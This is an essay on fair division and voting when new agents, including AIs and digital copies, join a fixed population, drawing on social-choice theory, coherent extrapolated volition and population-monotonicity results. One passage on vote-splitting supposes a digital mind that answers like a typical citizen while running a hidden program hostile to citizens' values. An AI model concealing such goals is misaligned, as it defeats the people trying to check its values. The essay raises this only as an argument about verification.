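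This is useful to a creator who has to ask the incumbents what they want, because they do best by answering honestly. But the theorem relies on a demanding standard of honesty, under which Gibbard counts a lie as successful even when the voter's ranking of the outcomes doesn't show whether the resulting lottery is better or worse than the honest one. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* studies what is possible under a laxer standard, partly because random dictatorships have a large variance and are bad at finding compromises.

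Suppose each side values its own favourite plan at 1, the other side's at 0, and a compromise at 0.8. The compromise might keep the land wild except for a belt of farms that satisfies most of what the Bs want. With five As and five Bs, a random dictatorship gives everyone an expected value of 0.5, so they would all be better off with the compromise. The same is true at seven to three, where the As get 0.7 and the Bs get 0.3. A side prefers the random dictatorship only when it has more than 80 per cent of the population. At nine to one, for example, the majority gets 0.9 and the minority gets 0.1, whereas the compromise would give both 0.8.

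None of this contradicts Gibbard's theorem. Any plan the lottery selects is the best possible outcome for at least one side, so no switch could help somebody without hurting somebody else. Before the draw, though, both sides can expect to do better on average under a different arrangement. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) credits the uniform random dictatorship with a high degree of fairness, because every agent has the same chance of being chosen, but makes the same objection about compromise. In its example, the members of a group disagree strongly about the best option but all have the same second choice, which the rule can never select.

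The case for a lottery is stronger when no compromise is available. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that when voters are split evenly between two options, no rule can pick one and satisfy basic fairness conditions without using chance. It also notes that risk-averse voters may prefer a sure outcome when a group seldom repeats a decision, because good and bad luck then have no opportunity to balance out. This concern applies to an AI that takes permanent control of everything, since the choice of its goals could hardly be repeated.

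One easy improvement is to let other incumbents choose when the winner has several equally good favourites. If the draw picks an A who wants half of the land wild and doesn't care which half, a second incumbent could choose among the halves, then a third among whatever options remain. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* calls this procedure random serial dictatorship and notes that it can be inefficient. It would still be better for the losers than an arbitrary choice by the winner, but it can't produce the compromise above, because the winner ranks that compromise below its own favourite.

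### An AI that serves everyone at once

The creator could give the AI a weighted combination of every incumbent's goals instead of picking one incumbent's. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, show how to do this in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trying to collect rewards. They add a term to the AI's own reward for how well the situation the AI leaves behind suits the other agents, multiplied by "caring coefficients" that set how much each agent counts.

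The AI could combine the others' interests by maximising the average, looking after whoever would be worst off, or counting only losses relative to the starting point. The table compares the first two methods with the lottery in the compromise example. Each cell gives the expected value for a member of the majority, then for a member of the minority.

| Split | Random dictatorship | AI maximises the average | AI helps the worst off |
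|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

At nine to one, the AI that maximises the average carries out the majority's plan with certainty, since this scores 0.9 and the compromise 0.8. The minority would have been slightly better off with the lottery. An AI that counts only losses might do nothing. If the nine start with nine tenths of what they want and the one with a tenth, leaving everything alone scores 0.82, the majority's plan 0.81 and the compromise 0.73, because the score doesn't count the minority's large gain from it.

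Averaging can be just as one-sided when the AI holds only an eleventh of the land. With linear preferences and a seven-to-three population, each hectare of wild land counts for more than twice as much as a hectare of farmland, so the AI would keep all its land wild. With logarithmic preferences, it would keep 70 per cent wild and farm the rest, which leaves each type with exactly its original share and no gamble. A creator who wants proportional treatment therefore has to build it in, because adding up everybody's goals won't always produce it.

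Someone also has to choose how much weight to give each agent. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, the AI's shortest route to an exit crosses a garden belonging to an agent called Alice. If the AI gives Alice no weight, it tramples her flowers. If it gives her some weight, it walks around them. If it gives her a lot, it builds a fence, which forces another agent, Bob, to take the longer route too. Bob might reasonably object to whoever gave Alice so much weight.

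The most ambitious proposal of this sort is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves better, wherever most of them would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives a rule for disagreements. If two people ask for juice and a third can bring only one kind, the third looks for a kind both would like, and flips a coin only if there isn't one.

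An AI like this has no goals of its own, or gives them no weight, so it is more like a shared servant than a new claimant. That removes most of the dilution, but someone still has to decide whose wishes the AI should combine. Drawing an AI's goals from a population raises the same difficulty.

### Who is in the pool

Whether a draw is fair depends on who the candidates are and how they are weighted. In a comment on the Arbital entry, one reader imagines several people arguing over the weights for CEV. One wants equal weight for every living person, while another, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence. A third wants to include all the humans who have ever lived, and a fourth, who has many children, wants to include future generations.

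When holdings are unequal, it is especially hard to choose between weighting a population draw equally and weighting it by wealth. Weighting by holdings is the natural rule for anyone who thinks the newcomer should leave expected shares unchanged. But if three Bs hold most of the land because their grandparents stole it, this rule also gives them most of the chance that the newcomer will share their goals. Weighting everyone equally transfers influence from the rich to the poor, which the rich will consider unfair, though the poor may think it overdue. The same reader asks what a considerate person should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow. People would justifiably object whether the dictator redistributed everything equally or left it all alone.

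### Hostile goals

Some incumbents may want others to suffer. If one of the ten does, its average share after a population draw is still a tenth, and with linear preferences the expected harm is no greater than before. That is not very reassuring if laws and neighbours restrain the hostile incumbent but nothing restrains an AI with the same goals, and not reassuring at all if the AI will control everything.

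Such a draw can do damage even if it is never held. Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary" way of settling moral disagreements, in which delegates bargain as though a randomly chosen delegate would otherwise get its way, though no lottery takes place. Arbital suggests this kind of bargaining for CEV. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* shows how a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible could exploit it. Everyone else has to bargain as though the fanatics might get their way, so they agree to a milder but certain punishment.

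In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives a numerical example. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good, and an empty future is worth zero. For the other 99 per cent, a random dictatorship has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1 per cent the whole future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictatorship.

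Cederborg proposes filtering preferences rather than people. An AI would ignore any preference about a particular person unless it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. He also warns against dropping the imaginary lottery, which gives minorities, including cruel ones, something to bargain with. Without it, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

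The Arbital entry considers filtering out some people, or parts of them, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish enough to permit the enslavement of artificial minds. The project's contributors would get a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of anyone's wishes that would lead them to act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors would vote on the new result too, and the AI would shut down if they voted no again. The entry argues that people whose wishes the AI left out could hardly complain, since they would have done the same to everyone else.

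Either filter could work in a population draw, with the creator drawing again whenever the goals turned out to be hostile. The expected-share result would then no longer hold for the excluded type, which seems right for torturers. But in less obvious cases, a filter could be abused. An A who thinks that ploughing kills wild animals for no good reason might call every farmer cruel, and excluding farmers would guarantee that the As won the draw. Cederborg's rule is narrower and so harder to abuse, but it protects only those who count as persons.

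### Killing, exclusion and copying

The seven-to-three population might have been seven to seven until the As killed four Bs. A population draw among the survivors gives the As a 70 per cent chance, up from 50 per cent before the killings. The draw still treats all the survivors equally, but it rewards the As for having killed the others. Declaring the four Bs ineligible instead of killing them would have had the same effect.

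Killing incumbents wouldn't affect a source draw, because the process that produced them doesn't depend on who has survived. The creator could also put the dead Bs' goals back on the list. The Arbital entry excludes the dead from CEV, on the grounds that "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary and includes everyone in the current political process. If most living people would, on reflection, want to honour the dead, the AI will do so anyway. That seems reasonable enough for people who died of old age, but if the living killed the dead to get their way, it leaves the decision to a population in which the killers have made themselves a majority.

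An agent can shift the odds by adding supporters as well as by removing opponents. If one of the three Bs makes ten copies of itself before the draw, the pool contains seven As and thirteen Bs, and the chance of a B newcomer rises from 30 to 65 per cent. A rule that new agents' goals must be drawn from the population prevents this only if it also applies to the copies.

A well-known thought experiment applies the same trick to CEV. A villain called Dr. Evil has learned to copy his mind into software but can't run it fast enough to compete with a project that is about to launch CEV. So he stores a trillion compressed copies of himself, each with one slightly different experience so that it counts separately. If CEV gives every human mind equal weight, the rest of humanity gets less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

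The proposed repairs all have drawbacks. Counting similar minds as one would stop Dr. Evil's copies from adding votes, but it would also give seven like-minded As a single vote, the same as the three Bs. Weighting minds by how much computing they do would favour those who can afford the most hardware. Using a list from before the copying began is simpler, and probably best when the copying is recent and obvious. But groups have always grown at different rates, and it is hard to say why a list from last year is fairer than one from a century ago.

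Dr. Evil's plan also depends on what his copies want. If each wants to rule the world personally, he has created a trillion rivals. This is the riverbank problem again, and it would discourage people with purely self-regarding preferences from copying themselves. But this obstacle may not last. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that evolutionary pressures on copied minds would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such copies would have no difficulty voting together.

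### One vote for each living human

The Arbital entry defends equal weight for every living human mainly as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. If one person asks for extra weight, everyone else has an equally good reason to ask, so equal weights are the obvious place to stop. The rule includes young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. They can't demand to be included, but ignoring powerless people who are alive and will be present in the future seems worse than ignoring the dead.

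The entry acknowledges a weak point in this defence. It leaves out animals partly because their wishes might be very strange, and partly because humans who care about animals can protect them through their own votes. But the people building the AI could use the same arguments to count only themselves, since other people's wishes might be alarming and the builders could protect anyone they care about through their own votes. According to the entry, the difference is that other humans, unlike animals, can support the project, permit it or get angry about it.

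The reader who listed the rival weightings doubts that this favours equality. A creator who wants to avoid conflict should give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight, which would mean giving more influence to the powerful. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI, which "does not seem like the most natural recipe for eliminating conflict!" The reader grants that there may be plenty for everyone who just wants a happy, normal life, but notes that many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, and these still compete for the same resources.

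Equal weight for living humans is easier to defend as a matter of respect than as a prediction about bargaining. But it isn't obvious that only humans are owed respect. If some of the ten incumbents are AIs with a capacity for a sense of justice, counting only living humans leaves out agents who, on Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, would have a citizen's claims. The argument based on who could object would add only the AIs with enough power to cause trouble.

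## What rules for dividing goods and votes require when someone joins

Economists who study fair division usually take the number of claimants as given. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), William Thomson asked what should happen when that number grows but the supply does not. He introduced a requirement called population monotonicity, which says that if supporting an additional agent takes sacrifices, every existing agent should contribute, so none may gain from the arrival while others lose.

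The rationale for the axiom is solidarity. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a book chapter, describes a newcomer whose claims are as legitimate as everyone else's. Meeting those claims will usually leave some incumbents worse off, and the axiom then rules out gains for the others. Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) gives the general principle that when circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction. Here, one of the ten agents is responsible for the change. Solidarity then applies to the other nine, and whether the creator should give up more than they do is a separate question.

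### Sharing the burden

Thomson's 1983 paper represents a division problem by all the combinations of utility that the agents could reach together. A solution is a rule that picks one combination from each problem. Besides population monotonicity, he asks for four familiar properties: nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse (Pareto-optimality), the agents' names make no difference, small changes in the problem don't cause jumps in the result, and the units used to measure each agent's utility don't matter.

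Only one solution has all five properties. It extends Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's two-agent rule to any number of agents. Each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could get, and that fraction is as large as the stock allows. The best-known alternative, John Nash's solution, maximises the product of the agents' utilities. It has four of the properties, so it must lack the fifth, population monotonicity.

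Suppose one A and one B care only about how a piece of land is used, and they lose the land if they can't agree. If a fraction w stays wild, the A scores w and the B scores 1 − w. Nash's solution maximises w(1 − w), which leaves half of the land wild. If a second A joins, the product becomes w × w × (1 − w), which is largest at w = 2/3. The first A's score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the B's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves half of the land wild in both cases, because each agent's maximum score is 1 and the highest score all three can have at once is 1/2.

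Any efficient, population-monotonic rule has to behave like this. Wild land and farmland add up to the whole, so any change in the split benefits one type of incumbent. A rule under which no incumbent gains when someone joins therefore can't change the split. If one A and one B start with an even split, the rule must keep it however many agents of either type join later.

With the original seven As and three Bs, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still leaves only half of the land wild. Nash's solution leaves 70 per cent wild, then moves to 8/11 if an A joins or 7/11 if a B joins, as equal holdings do. So if incumbents have outcome-regarding preferences, giving everyone an equal holding violates population monotonicity whichever type the newcomer is. A population draw keeps the split the same only on average.

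It isn't clear that this counts against equal holdings. The As can object that a rule that gives seven agents no more than it gives three ignores numbers altogether. The solidarity argument also starts from the newcomer's legitimate claim, but in this example the newcomer's arrival has no effect on how anyone uses the land. The axiom seems much more natural when each incumbent simply wants land for itself. Every solution mentioned so far then reduces each incumbent's share from a tenth to an eleventh, so they all give up the same amount.

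The egalitarian solution, which gives everybody the same utility, also passes. *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) shows that it is the only solution left if we slightly weaken Pareto-optimality and replace the requirement about units with a requirement that removing options nobody chose should leave the choice unchanged. Unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution requires us to compare one agent's utility with another's. In the land example, both leave half of the land wild.

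Nash's rule does better when agents divide the land into private pieces. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, report that the rule is population-monotonic if each agent cares only about its own land and values a collection of plots at the sum of their separate values. But agents often need their land in one piece, for instance to build a house. They prove that no population-monotonic rule can then be both Pareto-optimal and proportional, meaning that each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the total by its own estimate. They suggest a compromise that gives each agent a connected piece worth the same fraction of the whole by that agent's own estimate, and makes that fraction as large as possible. This rule is proportional and population-monotonic, but it can miss changes that would help some agents without hurting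 the others.

### When a newcomer changes prices

An obvious way to divide several goods is to give everyone an equal share of each and let them trade. Economists call this the equal-division Walrasian rule, after Léon Walras. There is a strong case that it is fair, because everyone starts with the same budget and so nobody prefers what someone else has bought. But Chichilnisky and Thomson (1987) showed in *The walrasian mechanism from equal division is not monotonic* that an incumbent can gain when another claimant arrives.

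Suppose a rancher and a gardener share 60 hectares of land and 60 units of water. The rancher needs two hectares and one unit of water for each cow. The gardener needs three hectares and four units of water for each greenhouse. Each starts with 30 hectares and 30 units of water. Together they can use all the land with only 55 units of water, so water is in surplus and its price is zero. The gardener takes ten units that the rancher can't use and runs ten greenhouses. The rancher keeps 15 cows.

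Then a fish farmer arrives who needs one hectare and ten units of water for each pond. Everyone now starts with 20 hectares and 20 units of water. Water is now scarce, and land is in surplus and therefore free. The rancher uses its 20 units of water and takes 40 hectares of land, enough for 20 cows. The gardener has only its own 20 units of water, enough for five greenhouses, and the fish farmer has enough for two ponds. The rancher has gained a third even though the same stock now supports an extra claimant, and the gardener has lost half.

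The table compares this with newcomers who have the same needs as one of the incumbents.

| Newcomer | Rancher's cows | Gardener's greenhouses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 |
| Fish farmer | 20 | 5 |
| Another rancher | 10 | 6.7 |
| Another gardener | 12 | 6 |

Anyone who accepts solidarity will think the fish farmer's arrival treats the gardener unfairly, since the gardener's loss supplies both the newcomer's share and the rancher's windfall. The rancher could reply that it took nothing from anyone. The gardener had no particular right to keep benefiting from water that was free only because the rancher had no use for it. The gardener also wouldn't be better off with the rancher's bundle, which contains the same amount of water.

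This conflict between solidarity and the absence of envy also arises outside markets. Thomson's survey reports a theorem by Kim that no rule can be efficient, free of envy and population-monotonic across a wide range of preferences. The proof needs at least eight agents and relies on goods that are nearly useless except in fixed proportions, as land and water are for the rancher. The market rule is population-monotonic when goods substitute for one another easily enough and people buy more of each as they get richer.

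One can also keep monotonicity and accept some envy. An egalitarian-equivalent rule makes each agent as well off as it would be with the same fraction of the whole stock, and chooses the largest fraction possible. In the example, that fraction falls from 4/7 to 2/5 when the fish farmer arrives. The rancher goes from about 17 cows to 12 and the gardener from about 8.6 greenhouses to 6, so both lose 30 per cent.

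A population draw would have ruled out the fish farmer, because no incumbent had such needs. In the table, both incumbents lose whichever of them the newcomer resembles, as solidarity requires. This protection is incomplete, because with three incumbents, a copy of one can make another better off in some markets. Incumbents can still expect that the newcomer won't want something nobody wanted before.

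### Doubling the agents and the stock

Growth doesn't have to hurt anyone if the stock and the population grow in the same proportions. Suppose an economy of one rancher and one gardener doubles, so that two ranchers and two gardeners share 120 hectares and 120 units of water. Prices can stay the same, so each rancher still keeps 15 cows and each gardener still runs ten greenhouses. Thomson calls a rule replication-invariant if, in such a doubled economy, it gives each agent and its double what the original agent had.

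Replicating the ten agents means copying each incumbent's goals once, as in the earlier plan for ten newcomers, and doubling the land. Each agent's holding and the split between types stay the same.

Drawing a single newcomer's goals at random from the population resembles this only on average. The newcomer may have a 70% chance of becoming an A and a 30% chance of becoming a B, but it has to become one or the other. The draw also supplies no land, so incumbents keep what they had only if the newcomer brings a holding as large as theirs.

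Even with enough new resources, adding an agent can fail to resemble replication on average once agents trade. Suppose a newcomer joins the original rancher and gardener, bringing 30 hectares and 30 units of water, and a fair draw decides which of them it resembles. If it is a rancher, the incumbents still have 15 cows and ten greenhouses. If it is a gardener, the extra demand for water raises the value of the rancher's share, so the rancher ends up with 18 cows and the first gardener with nine greenhouses. On average, the rancher has 16.5 cows and the gardener 9.5 greenhouses. The draw therefore favours the rancher, even though both incumbents had the same chance of being copied and the newcomer took nothing from either. Adding two newcomers, one of each kind, would have avoided this effect.

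### When nobody has to give anything back

Thomson's rules redivide everything whenever someone joins. In practice, incumbents may have built on their land, or the law may forbid anyone to take it. In *No Agent Left Behind*, Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2013) study agents who arrive one at a time, under a mechanism that may give an agent more later but can't take anything back. Their example is a computing cluster, where every job needs processors, memory and bandwidth in fixed proportions.

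Four conditions for fair division can be adapted to a setting where agents arrive over time. Each agent must do at least as well as it would with 1/n of every resource, where n is the total number of agents who will ever arrive. No agent may prefer another's allocation to its own. No agent can profit from lying about its needs. The fourth condition keeps the mechanism from holding back too much. When k of the n agents are present, no other way of dividing a fraction k/n of each resource among them should make some better off and none worse off.

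The second and fourth conditions conflict as soon as there are three agents and two resources. In the proof, the first agent needs nine times as much of resource one as of resource two, and the second agent has the opposite needs. Once both are present, the mechanism must have handed out two thirds of at least one resource, so one of them, say the first, must already have at least three fifths of its main resource. That leaves at most two fifths of that resource for the third agent, which will envy the first if it has the same needs.

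This newcomer wants exactly what an incumbent wants, so drawing a newcomer's goals from the existing population would not avoid the impossibility. Earlier arrivals can have an advantage even over a newcomer who shares all their tastes.

Kash and colleagues offer two mechanisms, each of which relaxes one condition. Dynamic DRF allows a newcomer to envy an earlier arrival, but only if the earlier agent has received nothing since the newcomer came. At each step, it raises the smallest shares, measured by each agent's main resource (the one it needs most), until it has handed out the permitted amount. In the example, the first two agents each get 60 per cent of their main resource. The third agent then gets one-third of its main resource, whereas all three would have had about 47 per cent if they had arrived together. Cautious LP never allows envy. It hands out only as much as it could later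 match for any newcomer, whatever its needs, so more of the stock goes unused early on.

Both mechanisms depend on knowing n in advance, which Kash and colleagues think is realistic when the agents have contributed resources to a shared system and someone has recorded the contributions. The ten landowners divided everything without planning for a newcomer, so if nobody has to give anything back, the newcomer gets nothing. If they had expected one AI, each could have taken an eleventh of the land from the start and left the rest in reserve. The AI's arrival would then not have reduced anyone's share, but the landowners would have had less land all along. If there is no limit on how many AIs might come, no fixed reserve is enough to guarantee everyone an equal share.

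### Equal votes and equal incomes

Voting rules can also let an existing participant gain when someone joins. The United States once distributed seats in Congress by Alexander Hamilton's method, which gives each state its proportional share of seats, rounded down, and then gives the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions left over. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai recount that adding Oklahoma would have given Maine an extra seat under this method. Legislators adopted a different method because of this and a similar paradox involving Alabama.

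Suppose a council has ten seats for two districts with 855 and 145 voters. Their quotas are 8.55 and 1.45, so they get nine seats and one. If a third district with 31 voters joins, the quotas become 8.29, 1.41 and 0.30, and the last seat goes to the second district instead of the first. The second district gains a seat because the third joined, even though the third gets none. This happens only because seats can't be divided, so it wouldn't happen with divisible votes.

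Copying causes a more serious problem. Shulman and Bostrom name three widely accepted principles that digital minds would bring into conflict: welfare payments that don't discriminate, political equality and the freedom to reproduce. Human populations grow slowly enough for a rich country to respect all three for a long time, but digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could supply the hardware. If each new mind had a vote, digital minds could soon form a large majority and control welfare payments and even property rights.

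An equal basic income could shrink below what a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom think distributing the money according to how much good it does wouldn't solve this, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, argues that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few consider this unfair to everyone else. Humans could likewise receive more than digital minds because their needs are greater.

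This reply seems right about what fairness requires, but following it only postpones the shortage. Imagine a fund of 1,000 units a month for 50 humans, who need 10 units each, and any number of digital minds, who need 1 each. The fund can support 50 digital minds if everyone receives 10 units, or 500 if everyone receives what they need. A 501st would leave the fund short, and digital minds could reach that number quickly. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly say that a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run, not just in the very long run.

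Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict how often they did it. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If we would accept these rules for humans, they may also be acceptable for digital minds. Having someone share their vote with their duplicates applies the same idea to politics.

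A bond would require the agent creating a newcomer to set aside land for it, which protects the other nine agents from dilution. A quota of one newcomer per incumbent would limit dilution, leaving each incumbent at least a twentieth of the land. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest guaranteeing existing humanity as a whole a minimum share, for example 10 per cent of all accessible natural resources and wealth. A similar guarantee for the ten incumbents would take effect after 90 newcomers, and any further arrivals would have to share the newcomers' 90 per cent.

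### Splitting a vote with a copy

Under the vote-splitting rule from *Ideas wanted*, anyone who makes a copy shares their vote with it, so the total number of votes stays constant. If copies begin with their originals' opinions, the balance of votes changes only when someone changes their mind, and making a thousand copies the day before an election would not affect the result.

Splitting a vote among copies works less well once the copies develop separately. Suppose an A splits its vote with a copy, and each of them then splits its half with another copy. Years later, there are four agents with a quarter of a vote each. One now agrees with the Bs, and the other three have little in common. Each is as much an individual as a neighbour who never made a copy and has a whole vote, but the law still treats the four as parts of the agent they came from.

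Another commenter proposed giving copies full votes after a waiting period, by which time they would have diverged from their originals. The commenter compared this with children, who learn their parents' values but can't vote for 18 years. But someone could design copies not to diverge, and the replies pointed out that there would be pressure to do so, since families of copies that kept voting together would gain power over those that drifted apart. Requiring a certain percentage of divergence wouldn't help much, because a copy could easily cheat by acquiring new tastes in food and music while keeping the same politics.

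Another suggestion was to wait until new minds had taken on the values of the rest of the population. But a mind might answer every question as a typical citizen would while running a hidden program hostile to those citizens' values. Dividing the original's vote at least doesn't require testing anyone's opinions. One commenter also objected to having the government specify how copies must differ from their originals so that they vote differently, arguing that such a government might as well abolish voting and decide the policy itself.

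Splitting is also less effective for goods than for votes, because trade can affect people whose holdings haven't changed. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, shows that under the market rule a trader may gain by giving some of its goods to an outsider, letting the outsider trade separately and then taking back whatever the outsider obtained. Two traders can also gain if one of them stays out of the market and they pool their goods afterwards. In one of Thomson's examples, this leaves them with 157.5 units of one good and 285 of another, compared with 120 and 280 if both take part. So even a creator who endows a newcomer entirely from its own holding might make the other incumbents poorer.

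### Whether a draw makes vote-splitting unnecessary

Vote-splitting lets a creator choose the newcomer's goals but adds no votes for them, whereas a population draw gives the newcomer a whole vote but gives the creator no say in how the newcomer uses it. If the only aim is to stop people creating votes for their own side, either rule is enough on average, provided nobody can add copies to the pool before the draw. The draw also avoids the problem of diverging copies, because no agent is left with a quarter of a vote.

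Assigning new voters' goals by lot favours no policy in advance, whereas a government that specified their goals could favour one. However, apart from luck, the newcomers' first votes add nothing to what the incumbents' votes already expressed. Giving newcomers votes therefore makes sense if they are owed a say, but not as a way to find out what the population wants.

Luck matters more if the creator can decide when to stop. Suppose a B in the original population can create as many newcomers as it likes, each with goals drawn from the current population. Under majority rule, the Bs begin with no control, so the creator has little to lose by continuing until the Bs outnumber the As and then stopping. The chance that the Bs ever outnumber the As is about 16 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent if every draw used the list of the original ten. With draws from the current population, type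 B's expected share of the votes stays at 30 per cent, because runs in which the Bs fall further behind offset the creator's successes. A creator who cares only about winning a majority won't mind those runs. With the original list, type B's expected share ends slightly above 30 per cent, because the unsuccessful runs drift back towards the original split. Fixing the number of newcomers before the first draw would remove the advantage of choosing when to stop, and vote-splitting prevents it altogether.

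A population draw also does not help incumbents who want to keep their own tenth of the say, or relieve a basic income fund that has too many claimants, so a society that used one would still need some limit on numbers. It would also have to check that newcomers held the goals the draw selected, which is no easier than checking that a copy has become a typical citizen.

If the creator gives up half its vote and a draw then sets the newcomer's goals, the creator's type loses influence on average. If the incumbent whose goals are drawn splits its vote with the newcomer instead, the As keep 70 per cent of the votes and the Bs 30 per cent, whatever the draw selects. But that incumbent may have opposed creating the newcomer, and it would lose half its vote because of someone else's decision.

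## Who can complain: incumbents, creators and the newcomer

An incumbent who dislikes the newcomer's arrival could make at least four complaints: "I have less", "my say counts for less", "the creator favoured its own goals" and "the creator gambled with my interests without asking me". One event can prompt all four, so people easily confuse them, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, extra land would satisfy an incumbent who has lost some, but not one who wants to keep a tenth of the votes.

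A population draw most directly addresses the complaint about favouritism. If a B creator copies its own goals, the As can complain that it took a little land from everyone and used it to strengthen its own side. They can't say this after a fair draw, even if it picks a B. But the draw still leaves each incumbent with the same smaller holding and vote as copying would. It also gives incumbents a new complaint, about the gamble, because copying leaves nothing to chance.

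A fair draw does not fully rule out favouritism, because the creator still decides whether to create anyone, when, and how many. For example, a creator who is a B could create nobody while the Bs are in the majority, then start holding draws as soon as they lose it. That creator would be favouring its own side even though every draw was fair.

### Who pays for a new claimant

The complaint about having less is about who should give up resources for a newcomer, a question philosophers have examined most fully for children. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents´ Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti points out that most egalitarian theories of justice take the number of people as given. They require that everyone get a fair share, but don't specify whether a new person's share should come from the parents or from everybody.

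She distinguishes the cost of raising a child from the cost of adding a member to society, who will have a claim to a fair share as an adult. For an AI, the cost of raising it would be the cost of building it, which the creator would normally pay. The cost of adding it to society would be the eleventh of the land that goes to the newcomer.

In Olsaretti's example, two people have 30 units of resources each, and one of them has a child. If everyone shares the cost, all three end up with 20, and a grandchild reduces each share to 15. Under a view called Parental Provision, the person without children keeps 30 throughout. The parent passes all 30 units to the child, who must later do the same for the grandchild.

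Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne argue for Parental Provision by imagining a parent who simply uses up 20 of their 30 units. This person can't then demand half of the 40 that remain, because the right to an equal share covers only what people start with. They think someone who creates another claimant is in the same position. Olsaretti lists Eric Rakowski, Bruce Ackerman, Paula Casal and Andrew Williams as defenders of other versions of the view. The argument's two premises are that people should bear the costs of their own free choices and that a just society can't excuse parents from this on the grounds that raising children is a better way to spend one's life than, say, sailing.

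In the ten-agent case, Parental Provision would require the creator to give up everything it has, since the newcomer would have a claim to a tenth. The table compares this with other ways of providing the newcomer's share.

| Rule | Creator | Newcomer | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the cost | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Creator splits its holding with the newcomer | 5% | 5% | 10% |
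| Creator makes up the others' losses | 0.9% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Parental Provision | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Parental Provision protects people only against net losses. Ackerman imagines a spaceship with a million people and a million grains of manna. He would let them have two million children, as long as they invested well enough to have two million grains when the children came of age. In the same way, an AI that arrived with its own tenth of the land would take no land from the incumbents. The view matters most for resources whose supply nobody can increase.

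Olsaretti (2017), in *Children as negative externalities?*, argues that various justifications for Parental Provision fail. The comparison with spending is open to question, because 20 units that someone uses up are gone, whereas a child who receives 20 units is a person with claims of its own. Also, each of the two people had a claim to 30 only because there were two of them. Olsaretti observes that we can't say what anyone's fair share is until we know whose competing claims count, so a defender of Parental Provision can't just assume that the childless person has a right to keep 30.

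The defender could reply that without such a right, any parent could shrink everyone else's fair share as often as they liked. This worry seems exaggerated for children, since few people have more than a handful and everyone was once a child whose share reduced other people's. The worry is more serious for AIs, because one creator could make a thousand in an afternoon, while most incumbents might never make any.

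John Rawls made a similar argument about countries. Two countries start with equal wealth and equal populations. One chooses policies that keep its population steady, while the other ends up with large families and less wealth. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the richer country share its wealth with the poorer one, because each had chosen its own path. On this view, if the As and the Bs lived in separate countries and the Bs created an AI, the Bs would have to provide its land from their own country. Drawing the AI's goals from the population of both countries would then give the As a 70 per cent chance of gaining an ally without giving up any land.

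The creator could also have a complaint. Suppose a B creator follows Parental Provision and gives its whole tenth to the newcomer. If it also gives the newcomer its own goals, the types keep their shares of 70 and 30 per cent. A population draw would raise type A's expected share to 77 per cent, entirely at the creator's expense. Parents who had paid for everything would presumably be outraged by a rule that gave their children randomly chosen values. Olsaretti assumes that people have a right to decide whether to have children, within limits set by other people's rights. A company that builds AIs doesn't obviously have a comparable interest in passing on its outlook, but it could still ask why the As should benefit from its land.

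The next table shows which complaints the other nine incumbents would have under three arrangements. In the last column, the newcomer's land and vote come out of the creator's own share.

| Complaint | Copying, everyone pays | Population draw, everyone pays | Copying, creator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have less" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "My say counts for less" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The creator favoured its own goals" | Yes | No | No |
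| "The creator gambled with my interests" | No | Yes | No |

A creator who provides the newcomer's whole share from its own gives the other nine agents less to complain about than one who draws the newcomer's goals by lot from those of the existing agents. But either the creator gives up nearly everything, or the newcomer gets half of what everyone else has.

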